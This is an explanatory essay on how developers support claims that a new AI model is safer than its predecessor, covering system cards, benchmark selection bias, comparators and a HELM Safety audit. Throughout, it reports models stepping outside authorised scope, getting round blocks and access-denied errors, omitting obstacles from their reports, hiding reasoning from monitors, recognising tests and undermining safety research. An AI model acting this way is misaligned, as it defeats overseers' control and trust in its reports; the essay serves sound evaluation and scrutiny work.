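# Claims that a new AI model is safer than the last, and the short-term evidence behind them

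## What it means to call a new model safer than the last

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and announced that the model "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor, in its *Safety overview* (2026), a list of seven points about the launch. "Aligned" means, roughly, that a model does what its users and developer intend and stays within the limits they set. OpenAI also describes Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" and concedes that the new model is harder to monitor.

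A comparative safety claim is a statement that one AI model is safer or less harmful than another, usually its predecessor. Developers do not make one at every launch. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

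To judge a claim that a new model is safer than the last, a reader needs to answer four questions. How did the developer arrive at the claim? Does it hold up once people use the model and outsiders test it? Who paid for the evidence? How can anyone measure the gap between what the developer tested and the harm people care about?

### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence appears in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. OpenAI introduces its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as a detailed report of its own work on the model, so the evidence comes from the company that sells the model.

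Many of the tests in a system card are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so people can compare different models on the same tasks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks that their designers had defined beforehand. About two thirds test a single prompt and answer, and 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, which counts minor and serious failures equally.

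In red-teaming, testers try to make the model fail by using misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes. Some developers now train other models to attack the model being tested. The same article reports on a paper of November 13, 2026, in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. A user can start with an innocent question and gradually change the context.

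Both methods produce many answers, which a grader then labels acceptable or not. The grader is a person or, more often, another language model.

### The parts of a claim

OpenAI's claim about Astra rests on several tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the one closest to ordinary work, a simulation based on 54,218 past tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI kept each conversation unchanged up to the last step, then had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo that step. An AI monitor labelled the results. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063% of tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%), which is the basis for the claim that Astra drew about half as many flags. That figure would have been different if OpenAI had made any of six choices differently.

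Which model looks safer depends on the behaviour measured. "Serious" here means level 3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4. OpenAI defines level 3 as conduct that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Milder flags fell less, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, and flags for searching out credentials became more frequent. The ranking of the two models reversed on a different behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, in simulated security exercises, the UK government's AI Security Institute saw Astra complete attacks outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol.

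The **comparator** is the model, or the dated version of a model, against which the developer measures the new one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has a table pairing each of six new models with an older one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of the same product, one from October 3, 2025 and the other from August 15.

The choice of earlier model can make an improvement look large or small. Anthropic ran several Claude models through the same test of whether they step outside the limits of their test environment. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports rates of 3.1% for the new Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The rate for Mythos 5.2 is 85% lower than for Mythos 5.1 but only 6% lower than for Opus 5.5. The choice can also determine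 whether a new model looks safer at all. Anthropic's automated audit found slightly more misaligned behaviour overall in Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5.

The result of a safety comparison depends partly on the prompts used. The Codex simulation used ordinary past tasks. Most safety tests use hard prompts, often picked because existing models handled them badly. OpenAI warns that error rates on such sets do not represent normal traffic. A set built this way can also favour the new model. One of the Astra tests used jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals) that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the earlier models to score lower.

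The measured improvement also depends on the instructions given to the model along with the prompts. In simulated office work, Sol produced an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%, so Sol's rate was more than five times Astra's. When OpenAI added the instructions that users get by default, which tell the model when to stop and ask for approval, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, a ratio of less than three.

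In the Codex simulation, the monitor used the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI found in separate tests that Astra puts less incriminating information into that text than earlier models did. Some of the fall in flags may therefore have come from the monitor having less evidence, and the two totals don't show how much. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI checked an AI grader of factual errors against human reviewers, and the two agreed 75% of the time. When staff looked into the disagreements, they found that the grader had tended to catch more real errors than the humans had.

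A rate depends on its denominator, which could be the number of claims, answers, conversations, tasks or users. OpenAI reported that the share of factual claims containing an error was 26% smaller for the fast version of GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, and that GPT-5 gave 44% fewer answers with at least one major error. The second figure differs because it counts whole answers rather than individual claims and leaves out minor errors.

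Counting people instead of messages has a similar effect. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reported 65 to 80% fewer undesired answers on mental health, gives two estimates of how often suicidal thoughts come up. About 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. The message figure is a third of the user figure, even though it uses the broader definition, because a person sends many messages in a week and only a few may be about suicide.

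Tests for a release take days or weeks. Apollo Research, an outside group, had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. Results can also change after publication. Within four weeks of publishing the Astra card, OpenAI had corrected its health scores, because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly, and had updated some of its alignment tests. OpenAI cautions that readers should generally not compare scores in one card with those in an older one, because its policies, graders and test sets change. Five consecutive claims that a new model is safer than the last would therefore not amount to a measured trend across five models.

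### From a test score to a harm

None of these numbers counts a harm. They are proxies. A proxy is something that a developer can measure early and cheaply, such as the share of test answers that break a policy, in place of the harm of interest. The outcome is what happens to people or systems: a death, an illness, a security breach. Medicine has the same distinction and calls a proxy of this kind a surrogate endpoint. Between the two lies a chain:

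test score → misbehaviour rate in use → what the user then does → harm

For a chatbot that people in distress write to about hurting themselves, the test score is the share of prepared prompts about self-harm that get an acceptable answer. The misbehaviour rate in use is the share of real conversations about self-harm that a fixed grader labels as undesired. After a bad answer, the person may ignore it, ring a friend or act on it, and the developer has no record of most of this. The outcome is whether the person is injured. With a coding agent, what follows depends on whether an engineer notices that the agent has used a password it had no permission to use.

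A developer can check the first link directly. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 card that the score on a test for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the new fast model. In early trials with real traffic, sycophancy became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The test score and the behaviour in real use improved together, though this was a preliminary measurement of one behaviour.

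Even at this link, a test score has to be combined with how often the situation arises. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

They applied it to an older Claude model. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of those about hate speech, so it looks about twice as bad on the second subject. But people also bring up hate speech more often. After the correction the estimates are roughly 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate speech. (A failure to refuse is still a proxy; the answer may be harmless.)

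The later links are harder to establish. In their review, Yu and colleagues describe a proxy of a proxy, in which a designer turns an idea such as safety into a set of scenarios and then turns the answers into a score. They point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve people's exposure to harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to anything outside the test. A drop from 0.48 to 0.23 may therefore reflect a large reduction in harm or a very small one.

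### Fewer failures, less harm, acceptable risk

Calling a new model "safer" can mean that it fails less often per answer, that it causes less harm in total, or that its risk is acceptable. Release tests mostly measure the failure rate, but readers can easily take "safer" to mean one of the other two.

A new model can have a lower failure rate than the old one and still produce more failures in total. Suppose it fails half as often per use but, because it is better, attracts three times as much use. It would then produce 1.5 times as many failures as the old model.

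| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million conversations | 10 | 5 |
| Conversations per day | 100 million | 300 million |
| Failures per day | 1,000 | 1,500 |

A developer can truthfully announce that it has halved the failure rate even if there are 500 more failures a day than before. Halving the rate reduces the total number of failures only if use less than doubles.

The effect on each user depends on where the extra conversations come from. If they all come from new users, each existing user is half as likely to encounter a failure as before. If the same people now talk to the model three times as often, each encounters failures 50% more often. The effect on the world depends on what people would have done otherwise. If the additional 200 million conversations had gone to a rival that also fails 10 times per million, the two services together would have produced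 3,000 failures a day, so 1,500 is an improvement.

Real estimates show the same effect of scale. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on scenarios in which American teenagers discuss a suicide attempt that led to injury. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave below-standard answers 12.5% of the time. The researchers then combined the results with estimates of how many teenagers use each company's service, how often such conversations occur and how far the answers fell short. The potential burden was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. These are rough estimates of exposure, and the researchers do not present them as counts of people harmed.

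Failures also differ in how much damage they do, so total harm is the number of conversations times the failure rate times the average harm per failure. A more capable model can lower the failure rate while raising the average harm. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, misbehaved less often than Anthropic's earlier models but could do more harm when it did. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the model's system card, Anthropic called it its best-aligned release so far "by a significant margin" and also judged that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model it had released.

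Whether a model's risk is acceptable depends on a fixed threshold, not on how the model compares with its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models, and the company released it. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users accurately what it had done.

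## How a safety improvement figure is produced

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT now gave 65 to 80% fewer undesired answers in conversations about mental distress. It had updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, after working with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. OpenAI also published results for each topic, so readers can trace most of the steps from the data to the 65 to 80% figure.

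The update covered three topics: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, meaning an attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what good and bad answers look like on these topics, and outside clinicians reviewed its definitions. OpenAI then used the guides both to teach the model and to score it. A better score therefore means that the model follows the guides more closely, but doesn't establish whether that helps people in distress.

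### Three sets of results

OpenAI measured the change in three ways. It estimated how often undesired answers occurred in production traffic, meaning users' real conversations with a released model. It had clinicians rate answers to difficult conversations. It also ran automated tests, each using a language model to grade answers to more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

| Topic | Fall in undesired answers, production traffic | Fall in undesired answers, clinicians' ratings | Acceptable answers, automated test |
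|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% (n = 677) | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (n = 630) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (n = 507) | 50% → 97% |
| Compared with | GPT-5, August 15 version | GPT-4o | GPT-5, August 15 version |

The headline figure comes from production traffic. If OpenAI had used the clinicians' ratings, it would have announced a fall of 39 to 52%. The automated tests give a wider range of reductions in failures: 61% for suicide and self-harm, 89% for psychosis and mania (from 73% of answers to 8%), and 94% for emotional reliance. Clinicians found the largest improvement on suicide and self-harm, where the automated tests showed the smallest.

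Some of this disagreement may come from the different baselines. The traffic figures and the automated tests compare the October model with the August version of GPT-5, from seven weeks earlier. The clinicians' percentages compare it with GPT-4o, the model that GPT-5 had replaced. On psychosis and mania, the October model's rate of undesired answers was 35% of the August version's in traffic and 61% of GPT-4o's in the clinicians' ratings. Both ratios could hold for the same conversations only if the August version had given about 1.7 times as many undesired answers as GPT-4o. For emotional reliance, the factor would be 2.9.

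This calculation raises the possibility that the August version was worse than GPT-4o and that part of the October improvement only reversed that decline. It does not prove this, because the conversations and the graders were different. OpenAI had already reported a decline on other subjects in the GPT-5 card, where the fast version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, though OpenAI's staff judged the bad answers on sexually exploitative content to be of low severity.

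The definition of a failure is also unclear. In its announcement, OpenAI describes the rise from 27% to 92% as better compliance with "desired behavior". In the addendum to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI gives what appear to be the same scores, to one more decimal place, as the share of answers that contain nothing its policies prohibit. An answer can fall short of the desired behavior without breaking a policy, so the August version's 73% failure rate is much more alarming under the second description.

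### What the traffic and the clinicians can tell

Production traffic comes closest to what users experience, but the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector finds 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other messages, it will return 90 relevant messages and about 1,000 irrelevant ones. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases. It also says that small differences in method can change its numbers significantly, and that its estimates of how common these conversations are may change materially.

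OpenAI published the percentage falls it measured in traffic, but not the underlying rates. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 20% of answers to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI also did not describe a randomised comparison like the A/B tests behind its earlier sycophancy figures, in which some users get the new model while others still have the old one. A simple before-and-after comparison would also reflect any change in who uses ChatGPT and what they write about. OpenAI attributes the fall for suicide and self-harm to the new model together with "additional safeguards", so that figure does not isolate the model's effect.

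The clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was acceptable 71 to 77% of the time. That much disagreement can make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose that each clinician mislabels 15% of answers at random, in which case two of them will agree about 75% of the time. If the true share of undesired answers falls from 40% to 10%, a drop of three quarters, their ratings will show a fall from 43% to 22%, or about half. The clinicians' lower percentages are therefore compatible with a larger real improvement. (The example assumes that every answer has a correct label. Clinicians may also disagree because the right response to a person in crisis is uncertain.)

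### Prompts on which the old model failed

The choice of prompts can change an improvement figure more than anything else. OpenAI says in the addendum that it built the tests around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". This is a sensible way to find out what needs fixing, but it favours the new model when the tests are used to compare it with an older one.

Take 100,000 prompts and two models that each fail on 1% of them, but on a different 1%. Neither model is safer than the other overall. A developer that has collected the old model's failures and uses them as a test will nevertheless see an enormous improvement:

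| Test set | Old model passes | New model passes |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 prompts | 99% | 99% |
| The 1,000 prompts that the old model failed | 0% | 100% |
| The 1,000 prompts that the new model failed | 100% | 0% |

If the two models' failures are independent, about 10 prompts will make both fail. The new model will then pass 99% of the prompts the old model failed, the same as its pass rate on the other prompts.

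Running the old model again on the selected prompts removes some of this bias. A language model can answer the same prompt well one time and badly the next. If a developer counts the original bad answers as the old model's score, that model gets zero even on prompts where it was unlucky. If failures were pure chance, with the same 1% risk on every prompt for both models, a fresh run would score both at about 99%. But if the old model reliably fails on the same prompts, its score will stay at zero. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases.

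Two of the tests, for emotional reliance and for psychosis and mania, did not exist when the August version of the model came out, so OpenAI ran them on that version later. It passed 50.7% of the time on emotional reliance and 27.3% on psychosis and mania. The October version passed 97.6% and 92.6% of the time.

OpenAI also ran both versions on eleven older tests, which allows a rough check on the effect of selection. Pass rates on those tests changed by between −0.8 and +12.5 percentage points, compared with gains of 47 and 65 points on the two new tests. Most of the older tests cover subjects that the October update did not target, such as hate speech. Two cover self-harm, which it did target, and failures on those fell by 47% and 44%, compared with 95% and 90% on the new tests.

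At least two things could explain this gap. OpenAI had introduced the older set before it released GPT-5, so the August version's failures probably had less influence on the choice of prompts. OpenAI had also been working on self-harm for longer, which may have left less to fix. The published scores do not separate the two effects.

A developer can avoid the bias by drawing prompts at random from real use, or by adding an equal share of prompts on which the new model fails. The second method is hard at launch because users have spent months running into the old model's failures, but most of the new model's failures haven't been found yet.

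The October update very probably did improve ChatGPT's answers. The clinicians' ratings, the traffic estimates and the automated tests all indicate an improvement, and the evaluation group Transluce later found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis. The size of the improvement is much less certain, and the automated tests are the weakest evidence of it.

### When models outgrow a test

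Developers keep looking for new hard prompts because old tests become saturated, meaning that recent models all score close to the maximum and the scores no longer distinguish them. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 card that its standard test for disallowed content was saturated. It introduced a harder set called Production Benchmarks, with multi-turn conversations that represent real use, and planned to stop publishing results from the older set.

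Replacing a saturated test makes differences between models visible again, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. A model that scored 99% on the old test may score 70% on the new one without having changed. If the developer builds the replacement from the current model's failures, the next model also starts with an advantage. The next model can still score lower, and the cases where the fast GPT-5 scored below GPT-4o were on this harder set.

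Percentages become misleading on a saturated test, where scores are near the maximum. A model that goes from 99.5% acceptable answers to 99.8% has 60% fewer failures, but the change affects only three answers in a thousand, and on a small test it could easily be chance.

### Choosing the model by its test results

Selection can also happen earlier, during training. Developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals and can test each one. If a developer keeps training and testing until a checkpoint passes, then releases that one, every model it releases will have passed, including any that are unsafe.

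A pass is evidence of safety only if a safe model is more likely to pass than an unsafe one. The strength of that evidence is a ratio:

P(pass, if the model is safe) ÷ P(pass, if the model is unsafe)

If the developer always continues until it gets a pass, both probabilities are close to 1 and so is the ratio. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the model was unsafe should still think so after reading the results.

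An unsafe checkpoint can pass a safety test by luck. If a checkpoint fails 5% of the time, it has a 36% chance of getting through a 20-prompt test without a failure. If the developer tests ten such checkpoints and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 99%. The real figure would be lower, because checkpoints from the same training run resemble each other. A checkpoint may also pass because it has learned to handle the tested cases and little else, or because it recognises tests and behaves well only during them.

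The best reply is that a careful developer does not select in this way and considers more evidence than the final pass. Once it has used a test to guide training, it can give that test less weight and judge the model on others. It can also examine earlier checkpoints and models. A model that was hiding bad behaviour would have had to hide it throughout training, including when it was less capable, and would probably have revealed it at some point.

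This reply is convincing to the extent that the developer kept some tests out of the process. Readers cannot tell from the final score alone how many checkpoints the developer tried or which results it used to make repairs. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence in the developers' favour, since a process that always ends in a pass would never have stopped a release. With GPT-6.2, the test results led to a repair. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted the point at which its models refuse high-risk requests after seeing them become easier to jailbreak. If OpenAI then repeats the test that prompted such a repair, a better score mainly shows that the repair worked on that test.

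### GPT-4 and NewsGuard in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after spending six months making it safer. On its product page, OpenAI said that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and 40% more likely to produce factual answers, "on our internal evaluations". It also reported that GPT-4 followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often. On a public set of prompts that tend to draw out abusive language, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

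OpenAI's policy tests again used prompts that the company described as challenging and that attempted to elicit unsafe or sensitive answers. The *GPT-4 System Card* also warned that OpenAI's safeguards were limited and "remain brittle in some cases". The product page put the 82% figure directly after a sentence about making GPT-4 "safer and more aligned".

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reached the opposite conclusion about its own subject within days. In January 2023, it had given GPT-3.5 leading prompts about 100 false stories, including conspiracy theories about the Sandy Hook school shooting and COVID-19 vaccines, and the model produced 80 of them. NewsGuard repeated the test on GPT-4 in March. Its *Misinformation Monitor* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce false stories and wrote them more convincingly. Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation,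 study finds* (2023) adds that GPT-4's stories contained fewer disclosures. That August, NewsGuard tested GPT-4 again with a random sample of 100 false stories from its database, and the model produced 98.

Both companies' results can be correct. OpenAI measured how often the models answered requests that its policies disallowed. NewsGuard measured whether the models would write up well-known falsehoods when a user led them to. A more capable model can do worse on NewsGuard's test because it writes more persuasive hoaxes. NewsGuard had also chosen its stories for their prominence online, not because GPT-3.5 had failed on them before.

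NewsGuard's test is also limited, because GPT-3.5 had already failed on 80 of the 100 stories, so the number of failures could rise by no more than 20, however much worse a later model was. The two-month gap between the tests matters less, because NewsGuard used the same procedure both times. Its result shows that a reader could not safely take the 82% figure to mean that GPT-4 was safer in general, though it does not refute the figure itself.

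### The practice in autumn 2026

In the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026, OpenAI still builds its main safety tests around cases that existing models handled badly. Its test of factual errors uses conversations in which users of earlier models reported a mistake. One measure is whether the new model repeats that mistake, so it can show that old errors are gone but cannot detect new ones. The other counts any error in the answer.

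Another test was based on a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which earlier OpenAI models had misbehaved. The incident centred on difficult tasks from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. For the test, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and put a second copy of the answer in a part of the system that the model was not permitted to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that part in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI has dealt with a problem close to the one it knew about, but OpenAI says the result provides limited evidence about other tasks.

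OpenAI can answer the worry about choosing checkpoints better than before, because it built two of the alignment tests after Astra had finished training. In one, a second model blocks an action and tells the first not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the model meets a barrier such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI cannot have trained Astra on these tests, but they could still be biased against Sol, the older model, if their designers revised the scenarios until it failed.

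The jailbreak tests in the card show why these two problems need different remedies. Half of the prompts in the fixed set come from an attacker model that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training. These prompts test whether Astra can resist unfamiliar attackers, but they do not remove Sol's disadvantage on prompts written to defeat earlier models.

A second jailbreak test is a fairer comparison. The attacker adjusts its approach in response to the model's replies, so each model faces attacks shaped by its own weaknesses. A model passes only if it withstands every one of a given number of attempts. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, which is stronger evidence than its lead on the fixed prompts.

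OpenAI has taken a similar approach in its tests on mental distress. It now uses simulated users who respond to the model's answers, and it checks every answer in the conversation, whereas its standard tests check only the last. Astra scored higher than Sol on all three October 2025 topics. But OpenAI built these tests around the failures of existing models, so the new model keeps some of its advantage.

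The choice of comparator remains a problem. Much of OpenAI's case for Astra is that it stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does. But OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 card that GPT-5.6 tended more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, although the rates were low. Part of Astra's improvement over Sol may therefore reverse an earlier decline, and comparing Astra with GPT-5.5 on the same tests would help to show how much. The comparator can also change for practical reasons. When Apollo Research measured how often the models' reasoning mentioned being in a test, it compared Astra with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

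Later that month OpenAI released a mental health test that does not start from a model's failures. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most earlier mental health tests focused on emergencies. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, the new test consists of 1,215 synthetic conversations that represent general patterns of use, and 53.5% of them involve no acute problem. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote scoring criteria and a third reviewed them. Each criterion can add or subtract up to 10 points, with more points for those of greater clinical importance.

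The mix of topics in MentalHealthBench still does not match how often they come up in ChatGPT, so a score on the test does not estimate how often real answers go wrong. Diario TI also points out that OpenAI designed the test, published the results and chose the grader, its own GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the test is open, other researchers can rerun it with another company's grader and see whether the ranking of the models changes.

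## When a model is safer on some measures and less safe on others

A system card can report dozens of safety scores, and a new model often does better on some and worse on others. Whether the developer can still call the model safer depends on whether "safer" refers to one quantity or to several, some of which can improve while others get worse.

The argument for a single quantity has three premises:

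1. Models that do well on one safety test tend to do well on others.
2. They do so because one underlying property drives all the scores.
3. That property is safety.

If all three are true, an average of the scores measures safety, and one bad result matters little, just as one bad exam matters little for a good student. Psychologists defend a single score for general intelligence with a similar argument.

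### An audit of HELM Safety

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University, reports this kind of average, the mean of each model's scores on five benchmarks. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (October 2026), Stewart, Botter and colleagues examined whether the scores could be explained by one property, "harmful refusal", which is their term for a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or policy-violating prompts. Developers train models to refuse such prompts, so this tendency is more likely than safety as a whole to be a single property.

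Four of the five benchmarks could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests, but three of them are saturated, with average pass rates of 92 to 94%. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, still distinguishes the models.

The researchers analysed the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench prompts. Of the prompts, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 embed a harmful request in a longer scenario, and 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Two language models graded each answer, and an answer passed only if both gave it full marks.

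The first test used item response theory, a method for analysing exams. Its basic formula is:

P(model passes prompt) = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability to refuse, b is the difficulty of the prompt, and a is how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns the result into a probability. If refusing harmful prompts is a single ability, one θ per model should be enough to predict which prompts it passes. The researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted several versions of the formula to the rest, and checked how well each predicted the hidden results.

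| Abilities per model | Prediction error (log-loss) | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One (best version) | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three, one for each type of prompt | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven, one for each subject | 0.255 | 77% |

Modelling three abilities gave better predictions than modelling one in all five random splits of the data, so the second premise fails for HarmBench. Copyright prompts are the main reason. A model's ability to refuse direct requests correlates at 0.785 with its ability to refuse embedded ones, but at only 0.451 with its ability on copyright prompts. Stewart and colleagues think that reproducing a text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training, which has little to do with recognising danger.

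When the researchers removed the copyright prompts, using two abilities instead of one still improved the predictions, but it reduced the error only from 0.293 to 0.278. A single score is therefore a reasonable approximation for dangerous requests.

The second test compared models by developer. If only harmful refusal matters, two models with the same θ should be equally likely to pass any given prompt, whoever made them. The researchers compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic and found 13 prompts on which models with the same θ performed differently depending on the company. When they matched the models separately on each type of prompt, only one such prompt remained. A second statistical method found 17 such prompts with the first kind of matching and 2 with the second.

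Most of the apparent differences between the companies may therefore come from adding together scores that measure different things. Two models can have the same total because one is better on copyright and the other on dangerous requests. However, the researchers warn that the separate scores use the same prompts they are meant to check, so these scores could also hide real differences between the companies.

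The newest models in the audit date from late 2025, and language models did the grading. Google funded the work and employs three of its eight authors, though the comparison of developers excluded Google's models.

Copyright prompts make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they can change which of two models looks safer. Suppose a new model passes 20 more copyright prompts than its predecessor and 18 fewer of the others. Its score goes up, even though it complies with a larger number of dangerous requests.

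The first premise is true only as a tendency. If the abilities follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.785 means that, of two models picked at random, the one better at refusing direct requests will be worse at refusing embedded ones about 21% of the time. It will be worse on copyright about 35% of the time.

### When safety scores follow capability

The third premise could fail even if all the scores rose together, because general capability might be what raised them. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study of dozens of open models, tested this by giving each model a capability score based on ordinary ability tests and checking how closely its safety scores followed. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

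More capable models tended to score higher on tests of truthfulness and of resistance to fixed sets of adversarial prompts. Capability had a fairly low correlation with scores on bias and on resistance to attackers who adapt. More capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy and on limiting knowledge useful for weapons.

A model that gives fewer false medical answers because its medical knowledge has improved is safer in that respect, but the developer would probably have achieved this without any work on safety. An average made up mostly of tests on which more capable models score better will tend to rise with each generation, even if the models become more sycophantic.

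The audit of HELM Safety adds a case in which greater capability can lower a safety score, because a model that has memorised more text can reproduce more of it. A more capable model can also be less resistant to attack. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra was easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra. The correlations in *Safetywashing* describe models from 2024, and the researchers expected some of those correlations to change.

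### OpenAI's Astra models

Even a narrow property, such as staying within authorised limits, can improve in one setting and get worse in another. In one of OpenAI's tests of office work, GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated security exercises, Astra completed attacks outside its permitted scope more than four times as often as Sol.

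The institute ran its exercises without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation. But the result is hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding, because Eastern Eye reports that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and did it anyway, for example when it believed the action was harmless. A developer with only the office results would have concluded that Astra stays within its limits better than Sol.

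GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release, shows how two desirable changes can conflict. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's Saachi Jain describes a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness", where laziness means giving up on a task when it becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

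Both changes could come from greater persistence. When an agent gets an access-denied error, it can stop, ask the user or look for a way around it. An agent trained to finish more tasks may stop less often, which looks like an improvement if the obstacle was trivial and a violation if someone put it there on purpose.

OpenAI required the model to meet a minimum standard on scope, whatever its other results. If it had averaged the scores for laziness and scope, the gain on laziness could have offset the loss on scope. With separate minimums, a developer doesn't have to decide how large a reduction in laziness would justify one unauthorised action, but it still has to decide where to set each minimum.

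OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Inaccurate reporting was one of the two faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1, yet GPT-6.2 left out known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI was evidently willing to accept some decline in the accuracy of the model's reporting.

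thezvi also quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognised more often that it was being tested. Its similar scores on most alignment tests are weaker evidence if the model is more likely to know when to behave well.

### Simula's criticism of Anthropic

A developer's written summary can hide a bad result, just as an average can. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic covered both in one system card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that Anthropic reported worse safety results "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

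Simula gives three examples of Mythos 5 being less safe than older versions. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the model was about seven times more likely to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against tests of its own behaviour. Simula also says that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker slips malicious instructions into a model's input, and that the model handled the risk of self-harm less well.

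The card only partly supports the charge. In the executive summary, Anthropic acknowledges the decline on suicide and self-harm, so it did not hide that result. It adds that changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions) for claude.ai, its own chat service, largely fixed the problem. Those changes do not automatically protect people who use the model through another company's product.

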